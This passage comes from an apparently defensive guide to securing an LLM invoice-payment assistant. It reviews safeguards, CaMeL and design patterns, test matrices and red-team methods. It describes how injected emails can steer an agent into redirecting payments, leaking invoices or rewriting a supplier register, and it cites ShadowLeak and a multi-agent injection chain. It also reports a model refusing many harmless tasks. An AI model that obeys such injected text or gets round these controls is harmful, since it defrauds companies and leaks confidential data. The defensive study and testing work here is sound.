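The reviewers therefore add S6, a list of permitted email recipients. Code in the email tool checks each recipient against the list and blocks emails to anyone not on it. An administrator maintains the list, and the assistant has no tool for changing it. If the model follows an emailed instruction to send invoices to a stranger, the tool rejects the request.

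Under S6, the assistant can't answer a new supplier until the administrator has added the supplier's address. S6 reduces the possible attackers from everyone with an email account to the people who control a listed address, but a listed supplier, or a criminal who has taken over its mailbox, could still try to obtain a competitor's invoices. S6 also controls only email, so the team has to deal separately with other ways data could leave, such as the image URLs in answers that Microsoft had to block in its own products.

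### Four failures that NVIDIA kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) summarizes six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, covering agents from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The exploitable agents typically had the same failures. For each failure, the last column of the table gives a question that could have revealed it in a design review.

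| Failure | What it allowed | A reviewer's question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No access control on the agent | Anyone on the internal network could use an agent that held another person's credentials | Who can send requests, and whose permissions does the agent use? |
| Tools that can run arbitrary code | Testers ran programs of their own on the agent's machine | Can any tool run a command, or write a file that another program will run? |
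| No limits on outgoing connections | Testers could send data out and control the machine from outside | Which outside addresses can the machine reach? |
| Secrets in plain text | Testers collected passwords and access keys | Where is each key, and can the agent read it? |

Reviewers could have found the missing access control and the open network without an attack, since both show up in the configuration. The tool list would reveal a command-line tool, but the other route to running code is harder to see. NVIDIA describes agents that had no such tool but could write to a settings file that a different program later executed. Reviewers might also miss some of the secrets, which NVIDIA found in command histories and code repositories as well as in the expected places. Finding them would require searching the machine, which is still inspection rather than an attack.

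Only the attacks could show how the agents behaved under pressure. Testers who claimed to be administrators or to be debugging often got what they asked for. In other cases, testers provoked a series of harmless-looking errors until the agent concluded that a secret was the cause and revealed it. Blocking outgoing connections slowed the testers down, but they still obtained credentials through the chat window.

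NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it assessed or how many had each failure, so readers can't tell from its account how common the failures are. The company also recommends its own product, OpenShell, among the possible sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). The four failures NVIDIA describes are still a sensible checklist, because each corresponds to a control that security engineers expected long before language models existed.

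### Remedies outside the model

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. NCC Group argues that a language model's permissions should change with the content of its prompt. The model should be trusted no more than the least trusted author whose text it has read. After reading a stranger's email, it should lose access to every tool the stranger would not be allowed to use. The same restriction has to apply to any model that later reads its summary of the email, because a prompt injection in the email may have shaped the summary.

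NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and permitting only the addresses that the task needs. It also recommends storing keys in a separate secrets manager and letting each program fetch only the keys it needs. The invoice assistant can keep the payment service's key out of the model's input, because the tool code can add the key after the model requests a payment. If an agent's task does require a credential, NVIDIA advises using a short-lived one with narrow permissions.

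Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as payments. NCC Group wants the person to confirm through a control that is independent of the agent, such as an ordinary button, so that a manipulated model can't press it. According to NVIDIA, developers who must keep returning to an assistant to approve its actions may start to approve them without looking. Reviewers should therefore estimate how many approvals a person will receive each day. A lower threshold for S4 would cover more payments, but people might check each one less carefully.

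These remedies leave a problem for the invoice assistant. When an employee asks it to pay an invoice from an email, it needs the payment tool while a stranger's text is in the prompt. Removing the tool would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the assistant from paying the invoice.

### Separating untrusted text from the choice of actions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six ways to build this into an application.

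| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through outside data, which the model never reads |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
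| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text and returns values that the planner passes on unseen | Falsify those values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Falsify data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the prompt once the model has acted on it | Influence the action taken before the removal |

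Usefulness tends to fall as the separation gets stricter. An action selector is immune to injections in outside data but loses most of a model's flexibility. Under plan-then-execute, an agent that answers questions from a database can no longer add a query based on the results of earlier ones.

One of the paper's ten case studies is an email and calendar assistant much like the invoice assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce its usefulness only slightly, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. The plan still doesn't stop T2 completely. When the user replies to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up additional confidential information and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. A dual-LLM design has a similar weakness, because the attacker can manipulate the model that drafts the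 reply. Even an attentive user might approve the reply. S6 would help by blocking it unless the attacker's address was on the list.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM pattern with a generated program. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. From these it writes a program in Python. Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to tell Supplier A when the company will pay the invoice in its latest email. A simplified program could look like this, where "reader" is a second model that has no tools:

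```
email   = read_email("latest from Supplier A")
number  = reader("Which invoice is this about?", email)
invoice = search_invoices(number)
text    = reader("Draft a reply with the payment date", invoice)
send_email("Supplier A", text)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. The planning model never receives the email, so an injection in it can't add a payment or a second recipient. But it can make the reader return a competitor's invoice number. The program would then fetch that invoice and send its details to Supplier A.

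CaMeL deals with this through policies on data. The interpreter tracks each value's source and the other values it depends on, and it checks the policies before each tool call. If a policy allows an invoice's details to go only to the supplier that issued it, the interpreter refuses to email the reply because it depends on a competitor's invoice. Somebody has to write this policy, and the search has to label each invoice with the people who may read it.

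Later evaluations found strong protection but a considerable loss of usefulness. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten defences with injections that a language model kept revising based on how well they worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models tested it also caused the largest drop in the share of harmless tasks completed. Two other defences that restrict what an agent can do, Progent and the researchers' own ROPE, reduced that share by at most 7 percentage points.

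*SecureClaw* (2026) reports testing CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's proposed system completed 59. The comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, so it may understate CaMeL's performance.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success less with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to finish its program before it received any data. When a search returned something unexpected, an ordinary agent could try another tool, but CaMeL could only follow the paths already in its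 program. Shumailov worked on both this study and the original system.

This limitation is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their planner has to foresee every pop-up and page layout. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The adapted agents' programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still choose which of the program's existing branches the agent followed. In one demonstration, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to a malicious website, because the program included a step for closing cookie notices.

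Reviewers can learn in advance whether a fixed plan would suit their application by looking at what users ask for. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside text. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the recipient to the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves the actions to the list as well, so a planner that can't read the list can't plan them in advance. Such requests are also the hardest to protect with a classifier. When PIGuard, an injection classifier, protected GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded on 54.2 per cent of these open requests and on 17.3 per cent of fully specified ones. The company could therefore have the assistant refuse requests like "do whatever this email asks".

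The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An injection in the applicant database passed through two agents as data. The coordinating agent's program then put the summary, which contained the injection, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers closed this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. If the invoice assistant were split into an email agent and a payment agent, a new review would have to examine what passes between them.

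### Relying on architecture or on a more resistant model

Developers can also try to make the model itself resist injections, by training it or choosing a newer one. The position paper calls this useful but insufficient, partly because researchers in image recognition spent years making models robust and attackers repeatedly found ways around the defences. An architectural rule holds whatever the attacker writes, and it keeps working when the company changes models. However, it makes the application less useful and takes work to write correctly.

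The evidence for resistant models has become stronger, however. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, found a measurable improvement from a model trained to resist injections and none from two architectural controls, one of them modelled on CaMeL. That control only checked commands before they ran and lacked CaMeL's interpreter and second model, so the result is weak evidence against CaMeL itself. It does suggest that copying only part of a design may not protect an application.

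A resistant model lets an agent react freely to what it reads. It can also help where architecture offers little protection; for example, no permission check can ensure that an email summary is accurate. But the rates above come from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero may not hold against attackers who adapt. Even a low rate is a problem when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each email had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

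Caution can make a model less useful. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark resembled an attack. Most application developers also can't train the model they use, so they depend on its maker to improve it.

For the invoice assistant, the case for architecture is stronger. Its tasks are narrow and the company can say in advance which payments and emails are legitimate, so S3 and S6 take away little that employees need. A general assistant for arbitrary office work would lose more from such rules, and its developers would have to rely more on the model or remove some of the assistant's powers. NVIDIA recommends architectural controls as the first line of defence, supplemented by recent models. It acknowledges that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but says that testers with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all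 of them.

### What a review cannot show

Reviewers can identify S1 as probabilistic, but they cannot learn from documents whether it misses one malicious email in ten or one in a thousand. Even a published figure may be misleading. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but 28 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded.

A sound design can also have faulty code. CaMeL's interpreter is supposed to track every dependency between values, but Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it misses some. If untrusted data determines whether the program changes a value, the interpreter may still label that value as trusted. S6 could fail if a developer checked the main recipient against the list but forgot the people in copy, a mistake the design document would not show.

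Correct code can enforce the wrong rule. According to the position paper, enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy expresses what the company wants, and checking this is an open research problem. For example, reviewers can read the list of permitted recipients without noticing that one address belongs to a former supplier.

Finally, reviewers can't question a connection that isn't on the diagram. Suppose a developer connected the assistant to an outside error-reporting service that receives the whole prompt whenever a tool fails, and the diagram doesn't show it. Confidential invoices could leave the company this way even if S6 worked perfectly. An attacker would only need to send an email that makes a tool fail after the search.

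## Testing each safeguard against the threat it addresses

A company should test every safeguard it relies on against each threat that the safeguard is meant to address. The design review concluded that S3 would refuse a payment to an unknown account, but only a test can show whether the payment service does so. Passing all these tests is necessary but not enough, because safeguards affect one another and the list of threats may be incomplete. The team also has to test safeguards together and have a red team attack the whole application.

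### A record for each threat and safeguard

A tester told only to "test the classifier" doesn't know which result would count as a failure. The team therefore writes a short record for each pair of threat and safeguard. Each record includes a claim about what the safeguard does to the threat and an assumption that must be true for the claim to hold. Four of the invoice assistant's records might look like this, with illustrative results.

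| Threat | Safeguard | Claim | Assumption | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | S1 | Flags at least 90 per cent of emails that try to redirect a payment | The test emails resemble real attacks | Run 200 prepared emails through the classifier | Passed: missed 20 |
| T1 | S3 | Refuses every payment to an account that is not on the register | The register is correct | Send such a payment straight to the payment service | Passed: refused |
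| T2 | S6 | Blocks every email with an unlisted recipient | All emails leave through the email tool | Put an unlisted address in each recipient field in turn | Passed: blocked each time |
| T3 | S5 | Returns only invoices that the employee may open | The search knows which employee is asking | Search as employees of several departments | Passed: returned no forbidden invoice |

S3's claim covers every payment, so a single payment that gets through refutes it. S1's claim is about a rate, so one missed email is little evidence against it. A tester can't use a vague claim like "S1 protects against prompt injection" because no result could refute it.

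Assumptions need separate checks. For S6, an administrator confirms that the assistant's machine can't reach any other mail server. For S3, the team compares the register with the suppliers' contracts and finds no errors, which shows that the register was correct on that day.

### The matrix of threats and safeguards

The records fit into a matrix with a row for each threat and a column for each safeguard. Each filled cell stands for one record.

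| | S1: classifier | S2: prompt rule | S3: account check | S4: human approval | S5: permission check | S6: recipient list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1: redirected payment | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents, above 1,000 euros | – | – |
| T2: invoices sent out | Prevents | Prevents | – | – | Limits | Prevents |
| T3: another department's invoices | – | – | – | – | Prevents | – |

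S5 appears in the row for T2 because the assistant searches with the permissions of the employee it is working for. A malicious email can still make the assistant send out invoices that the employee is allowed to open, but no others.

S5 is the only safeguard filled in on the row for T3, so it deserves especially thorough tests. A row with no filled cells shows a threat without a safeguard. A row for the huge attachment that keeps the model busy would be empty, and the company would have to limit the size of attachments or accept the risk.

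An empty column means that a safeguard addresses none of the three threats. For example, a filter for offensive language in replies would have an empty column. Either the team forgot a threat, such as an insulting email to a supplier, or the filter would delay every reply for no good reason.

### OWASP's catalogues of requirements and tests

A team can take some of its claims and tests from OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of security requirements that testers can check one by one. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in twelve chapters, on subjects including training data, access control, agents and monitoring. For example, one requirement in the chapter on agents is to verify that the credentials an agent uses to identify itself change on a defined schedule.

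Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other valuable targets. The invoice assistant handles confidential invoices and prepares payments, so the company should aim for Level 2.

For each requirement, the standard's research wiki describes the threat addressed, with known attacks and incidents; a way to verify the requirement, with audit steps, tools and the evidence to collect; and gaps, such as immature tools. This covers much of what the team needs for a record, but the team still has to state what its own safeguard does and test it. The team may also find threats it has not listed by reading the standard's chapters on the parts of its system.

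OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which the foundation still classes as an incubator project, begins with threat modelling and maps OWASP's threats onto the architecture of an AI system. It then sets out 32 tests, with 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for the infrastructure and 5 for the data. Each test has an identifier that a team can copy into its records. AITG-APP-02, on indirect prompt injection, fits both T1 and T2, and AITG-DAT-02, on data leaving a running system, fits T2. A test chosen this way can show whether an email redirects a payment, but if the attack fails, the team still has to work out which safeguard stopped it.

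### The order of the tests

Testers should confirm that a safeguard works in normal use, then test it alone, and then in the complete application. OWASP's *AI security testing* explains that without a baseline from normal use, testers can't distinguish a safeguard that fails under attack from one that never worked.

For the invoice assistant, testers pay a registered supplier, write to a listed address, search for an invoice that the employee is allowed to open, and check that ordinary emails get past the classifier. These tests also reveal safeguards that stop attacks only because they block nearly everything. The thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about building regulations from a collection of documents. An attacker adds documents with false values, such as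 the wrong minimum staircase width. One of the three defences checks each finished answer and withholds it if a second model can't confirm it from the evidence.

On its own, this answer check cut the attack success rate from 15.7 to 4.6 per cent, below the thesis's threshold of 7.9 per cent. But the system refused to answer 72 per cent of the attacked questions, and its accuracy on unattacked questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent. All four settings that included the answer check met the threshold by refusing, so a tester who looked only at attacks would have approved them.

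#### Testing a safeguard alone

To test a deterministic safeguard alone, the tester leaves the model out. For S3, the tester writes the request that a manipulated model would write and sends it straight to the payment service in a test copy of the system. OWASP recommends testing tool calls this way, by sending them directly to the access-control layer. These tests take little effort, so the tester can try many variants, such as an account number with one digit changed, an account the company deleted last month, or an account that belongs to a different supplier. The last variant shows whether S3 looks for the account under the right supplier or anywhere in the register.

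Testing S5 requires searching with several employees' credentials and comparing each set of results with what that employee can open in the invoice archive. According to OWASP, a search that returns a forbidden document fails this test even if the model leaves the document out of its answer, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. OWASP also advises testers to restrict access to a document or delete it, and check that it disappears from the search index and from any stored copies of earlier results.

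S4 consists of code and a human approver, and each needs its own test. Test payments of 999, 1,000 and 1,001 euros show whether the code holds the right ones. To test the approver, the company can mix payments with wrong account numbers in with genuine ones and count how many the approver rejects.

Testers need a model to test S2, since it is only a sentence in the prompt, but they can replace the tools with dummies that only record each call. The recorded calls show how often the model follows instructions in a malicious email, whatever S3 or S6 would have done next.

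#### Testing it in the complete application

When testing the complete application, the tester should deliver the attack the way a real attacker would. For T1, the tester sends an email from an outside account and then checks the payment service for payments. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions, configuration and filters as in production.

These tests can reveal faulty connections between parts that work well alone. S5 might pass every isolated test, but if the assistant logs in to the search with one shared account, S5 will check that account's permissions rather than those of the employee asking. Data can also take a route that a safeguard doesn't cover. In the thesis on building regulations, another defence blocked passages from documents not on an approved list. The system stored each document twice, as passages and as a graph of the facts in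 them. When a genuine amendment was added to the system but not to the list, none of its passages reached the model, but its wording still did, through the graph, for 14 of the 16 questions checked. This amendment was harmless, but a tester who examined only the passages would have thought the filter had kept it out.

### Masking

When an attack on the complete application fails, the tester knows only that something stopped it. Masking occurs when one safeguard seems to work because another stopped the attack first. If S1 blocks the test email, no forbidden payment reaches S3, and the test passes even if S3 is broken. The company would then discover the fault when an attacker found a wording that S1 misses.

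In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran 17 attacks against small programs that imitated AI-enabled applications, each with different safeguards. One program had only usage controls: a cap on answer length, a list of permitted models and a limit of five requests per second. Maiorano had not expected these to protect confidential data, but recorded data leaks fell from nine to zero. The attack needed several requests, and the rate limit interrupted it before the leak. Maiorano points out that if a company later raised the limit for its heaviest users, it would reopen the leak without noticing.

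The same rate limit distorted a larger test of reworded attacks. At full speed, the program with all safeguards blocked 98 to 100 per cent of the attack requests. When Maiorano sent the original attacks slowly enough to stay under the limit, the program blocked only 10 per cent of them. These percentages are weak evidence about real products because the programs were so simple. But a rate limit could inflate the results of a fast test on any application, and an attacker can avoid the limit by sending requests slowly.

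A safeguard can also go untested because an earlier one blocks every attack. *MutMem* (2026) tested poisoned entries in an AI agent's long-term memory. Without defences, the system selected a poisoned entry for 94 of 100 targets. Signed labels on the stored entries were enough to prevent any poisoned entry from being selected. A further defence, which withholds suspicious entries from the model, then had nothing to withhold, so the paper rightly gives no estimate of how well it works. The matrix should list a safeguard masked in this way as "not tested" rather than "passed", because the test did not show whether it works.

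Testing each safeguard in isolation prevents one from masking another's failure, but it doesn't test the connections between components. In a test of the complete application, the team can log which safeguard acted on each attack, then disable that safeguard in a test copy and repeat the attack. The model can also mask the safeguards behind it. If it refuses to follow the malicious email, the test doesn't show whether S3 or S6 works, and a later model may not refuse. To test those safeguards, the team can replace the model with a short script that always requests the forbidden payment or email.

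### Combinations of safeguards

Each of the six safeguards can be on or off, which gives 64 combinations. Fourteen of them are the most useful to test. The team should run these in a test copy with no real money, and repeat each attack several times per combination because the results vary.

| Setting | Number | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on | 1 | Whether the attack succeeds against the application that employees use |
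| All off | 1 | Whether the attack works at all |
| One off, the others on | 6 | Whether the other five stop the attack without it |
| One on, the others off | 6 | What the safeguard achieves without help |

Testers can easily forget to run an attack with all safeguards off. If the attack fails even then, they can't learn anything about the safeguards from its failure in the other settings.

Testing fourteen settings can still miss a weakness that appears only when two safeguards fail together. Suppose an email that gets past S1 and S2 requests a payment of 5,000 euros to an unknown account. With S3 off, the approver notices the account and rejects the payment. With S4 off, the payment service refuses it. The money would leave if both were off, so these results don't show that the company can do without both safeguards.

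The matrix offers a better way to save work, which is to test each threat against every combination of the safeguards that address it. Four safeguards address T1, four address T2 and one addresses T3, so this takes 16 + 16 + 2 = 34 pairings of a threat and a setting, compared with 42 for testing all fourteen settings against all three threats. But this leaves out any safeguard whose cell in the threat's row is empty, as the cell for Maiorano's rate limit would have been in the row for data leaks. As a precaution, the team can log every safeguard that acts during a test, whether or not the matrix lists it for that threat.

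#### How much two safeguards achieve together

Suppose, for illustration, that tests show S1 misses 10 per cent of malicious emails and S2 fails on 20 per cent. By the same reasoning as in the design review, 2 per cent get past both if the failures are independent, and up to 10 per cent if they coincide. The team can't determine which figure is closer from separate results, so it has to record how both safeguards respond to the same emails.

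*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports results for all eight on/off combinations of three defences in a customer-support chatbot. The first screens the user's messages, the second labels each text in the prompt by its source and scans retrieved documents, and the third checks the answers. The last column below is calculated from the results for each defence alone, assuming that each lets through a fixed share of attacks independently of the others.

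| Defences on | Attack success rate | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4% | – |
| Message screening | 44.2% | – |
| Source labels | 51.8% | – |
| Answer check | 38.6% | – |
| Screening and labels | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Screening and answer check | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Labels and answer check | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

If the misses had coincided completely, all three defences together would have done no better than the answer check alone, at 38.6 per cent. The actual figure, 11.3 per cent, is better than it would be if the misses were independent. This may be because the defences cover different attacks. Source labels can catch an injection in a retrieved document, but message screening can't. S1 and S2 both deal with the same malicious email, so their misses may coincide more often.

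There are also reasons to be careful with these figures. The attacks came from a static test set, but an attacker who adapts can look for wordings that get past every defence at once. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, are old. It is also odd that all three defences together reportedly blocked 4.8 per cent of harmless questions, while message screening alone blocked 5.1 per cent. Screening comes first and doesn't depend on the other two, so adding them should not have lowered the number of questions it blocks.

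#### Removing one safeguard from a full set

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a chatbot with and without its output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing pieces of the prompt. The prompt held three secrets, and an attacking program revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. With all safeguards on, none of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 did, but none revealed a secret. The other safeguards therefore made the leaks less serious, though they did not stop them all.

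The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence for the filter than it appears. The filter searched answers for exact pieces of the prompt, and the scoring program searched for nearly the same thing, so an answer containing a disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Testers of S6 would make a similar mistake if they looked for forbidden emails only in the email tool's own log. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends.

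### What it means to switch a safeguard off

If the team switches S4 off, a payment of 5,000 euros might go through at once, or it might wait forever for an approval that nobody can give. In the second case, every attack that attempts a large payment fails even with S4 off, so S4 appears unnecessary.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Their research group had built BARBICAN, a gateway that screens tool calls for prompt injection. Simple rules and scores decide most cases, and a classifier judges the borderline ones. The researchers ran 25,000 prompts through the gateway and counted the decisions that changed when they switched the classifier off.

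| What happened to the classifier's prompts | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| The gateway treated them as allowed, subject to its later checks | 674 |
| The gateway left them unresolved, which normally means blocked | 135 |
| The gateway used its built-in fallback for a missing classifier | 12 |

The researchers then kept the classifier running but overwrote all its verdicts, first with "malicious" and then with "harmless". The two runs differed on only 152 prompts, so no classifier in that position could have changed more than 152 decisions. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier there could not have prevented a legitimate prompt from being blocked. A much stronger classifier changed 16 decisions in the same position and 1,015 in an earlier one.

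These figures come from one system, and the researchers' simulation of a different gateway shows that the problem is not universal. In that simulation, the classifier received a balanced mix of attacks and harmless prompts, and removing it had about as large an effect as overwriting its verdicts. But SafeHarness, a defence from another group, has the same weakness as BARBICAN. In its code, a simple rule flags an input before a language model judges it, and the model's verdict can't remove the flag.

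Few developers would notice such a problem with their usual methods. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, 16 measured the contribution of each part by removing or isolating parts. None overwrote verdicts, and only one stated clearly what happened to the inputs of a removed part. The researchers ask developers to report three things:

- how many of the inputs that reach a safeguard are attacks, and how many attacks and harmless inputs it can let through;
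- what happened to those inputs when they switched the safeguard off;
- the results with its verdict fixed at "malicious" and at "harmless".

Testers can easily overwrite the verdicts of S1, the email classifier. If they mark every email harmless, they can see how well the safeguards after S1 work. If they mark every email suspicious and the emails still reach the model, the classifier is not connected to anything that blocks them.

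### Objections to testing safeguard by safeguard

Separate tests can't reveal how safeguards interact, so their results can't simply be added up. In the thesis on building regulations, the filter for unapproved documents raised the share of correct answers under attack by 43.5 percentage points when it was the only defence, but by 14.8 points when the answer check was also on. Adding the answer check to the filter reduced correct answers from 86 to 19 per cent, because it withheld answers that would have been right. Testing combinations as well can reveal such interactions, while isolated tests help find the faulty part when a combination fails.

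Some safeguards address many threats, so a column in the matrix can have several filled cells, and each should have its own test. For example, S1 may recognise emails about new bank accounts but miss polite requests for copies of old invoices. Logging does not prevent attacks, but it can still have a cell in a row for repudiation.

The matrix covers only the threats that the team listed. Catalogues such as the AISVS help teams avoid missing known kinds of threat, and OWASP asks testers to state which threats, data sources and boundaries they did not test. Neither helps with a threat that is missing from both the catalogue and the team's list. A red team can find some of these threats because it starts from an attacker's goal.

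Testing costs are a more serious problem for large applications, because 20 safeguards can be turned on and off in more than a million combinations. Testing with only one safeguard off, only one on, all on, and all off takes just 42 combinations, but misses most interactions. Maiorano suggests fractional designs, which use a small set of combinations chosen to reveal the main effects and some interactions. Combinations are most likely to matter in rows of the matrix with several safeguards. Tests of deterministic safeguards can run automatically in seconds, so most of the budget should go to testing probabilistic ones, starting with the threats that would do the most damage.

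A full matrix can also create false confidence. In Maiorano's first experiment, a filter for suspicious phrases stopped all six jailbreak attacks, so its cell would have read "passed". On a broader set, the filter blocked 4 of 20 attacks, and after a language model reworded them, it blocked 5 of 100. The team can reduce this danger by recording in each cell the number and source of the attacks, the date, and the model version.

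That would not help with a wrong assumption. Neither the design reviewers nor the testers asked whether an email could make the assistant change the register, yet the row for T1 would still list four safeguards, including a deterministic one that refused every forbidden payment in the tests.

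## Red teaming: attempting to exploit the whole application

Red teamers choose their own route to an attacker's goal, so they can run into wrong assumptions that reviewers and earlier testers shared, such as the one about the supplier register.

### From goal to report

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. The team chooses a harmful impact and then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. In its experience, this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than starting from attack techniques. The company with the invoice assistant asks its testers to get a payment into an account they control, but doesn't tell them how to do it.

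Next, the company and the testers agree on the scope. An article on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms and consultancies, describes how one firm assesses AI agents. It first settles which test accounts it will use, which data it may access, which actions are off limits, when it must stop and whom to contact about an urgent finding. For the invoice assistant, the testers might have to stop as soon as a message reaches a real supplier. The company authorises the test in writing, because much of the testing would be illegal without its permission. It also needs permission from anyone else whose systems the test will touch, such as an outside payment provider.

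What the testers know and what they can access are separate decisions. The attacker in T1 can only send emails, so the testers may act only through an outside email account, but they receive the diagram, the prompt template and the list of tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes an attacker who knows the system's design. This assumption is standard in security research because the result then depends on the strength of the defence, not on the attacker's ignorance. Sharing the design also saves the testers days of guesswork, but the company learns little about how long an attacker without that information would need to succeed.

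During reconnaissance, the testers find out what the application can do. The firm on Mondaq often finds that an agent can do more than its product team intended, because a feature added for convenience has wider uses. For example, a tester posing as a supplier emails the invoice assistant and asks it to correct a phone number. The assistant replies that it has updated the record, so the tester knows that an email can change the register.

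The testers then attempt attacks and revise them based on what happens. An attack may take several steps, none of which looks serious on its own. In one Microsoft operation, testers got an application to reveal its internal functions, used an indirect injection to make it write a program that called those functions, and obtained users' private data by running the program. OWASP advises testers to spread some attacks over many messages, since a restriction that holds in the first exchange may fail by the tenth.

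If an attack works, the testers restore the test copy to its original state and repeat the attack, because a note left in the assistant's memory by an earlier attempt might have caused the success. They also record how often the attack works.

The final report lists the findings and the success rate of each attack. Microsoft's red team leaves the fixes to the product teams.

### Why the goal is an effect

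A tester who reads only the model's answers can miss real attacks. The tester can also report false ones, because the model may generate a message confirming a change to a bank account without having called any tool.

For agents that use tools, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent makes a specific tool call with the correct values. A call that sends money to a mistyped account would not help the attacker, although it might still harm the company. In the invoice assistant, the payment service can refuse even a correct call, so the red team counts a success only when the test payment service records a payment to the testers' account.

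Testers also have to look where an attack takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. An email made the feature search a user's inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might both have shown no sign of it.

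The chosen effect also determines which attacks are relevant. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that attacks on a bank's chatbot should concern banking, or their success rate will be a poor measure of the chatbot's security. In some operations, Microsoft's team plays ordinary users who cause harm by accident instead of attackers, because the same harm is arguably worse if it happens without anyone trying to cause it.

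### The supplier register

The testers choose a supplier whose invoices are usually below 1,000 euros. They send the assistant 40 emails that present a new bank account as a routine change, rewording them as they learn what works. In this illustrative test, S1 flags 25 of the emails, and the model does not follow the instruction in another 9. The remaining 6 lead the assistant to replace the supplier's account number in the register with the testers' own.

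Nothing else happens until an employee asks the assistant to pay a genuine invoice for 900 euros. The payment service finds that the receiving account matches the register and makes the payment. S4 does not apply because the amount is below 1,000 euros. A larger payment would go to an approver, who might well approve it because the account matches the register. The supplier notices only when the money fails to arrive, and the attacker may have received several payments by then.

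S3 does what its developers specified. It also passed its tests, which sent payments to accounts not on the register but never changed the register first. The safeguard and the attacker's email both depend on the same record, which the assistant is allowed to edit.

The threat model had mentioned that an email might change a supplier's record. The diagram had an arrow from the tool code to the register, but it didn't show that the assistant's account could overwrite bank details without approval. The reviewers could see that S3 relied on a correct register, but they treated its correctness as the accounting department's responsibility. The testers had the same diagram but found the account's permission to change the register by asking for a new phone number.

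### Coverage in four layers

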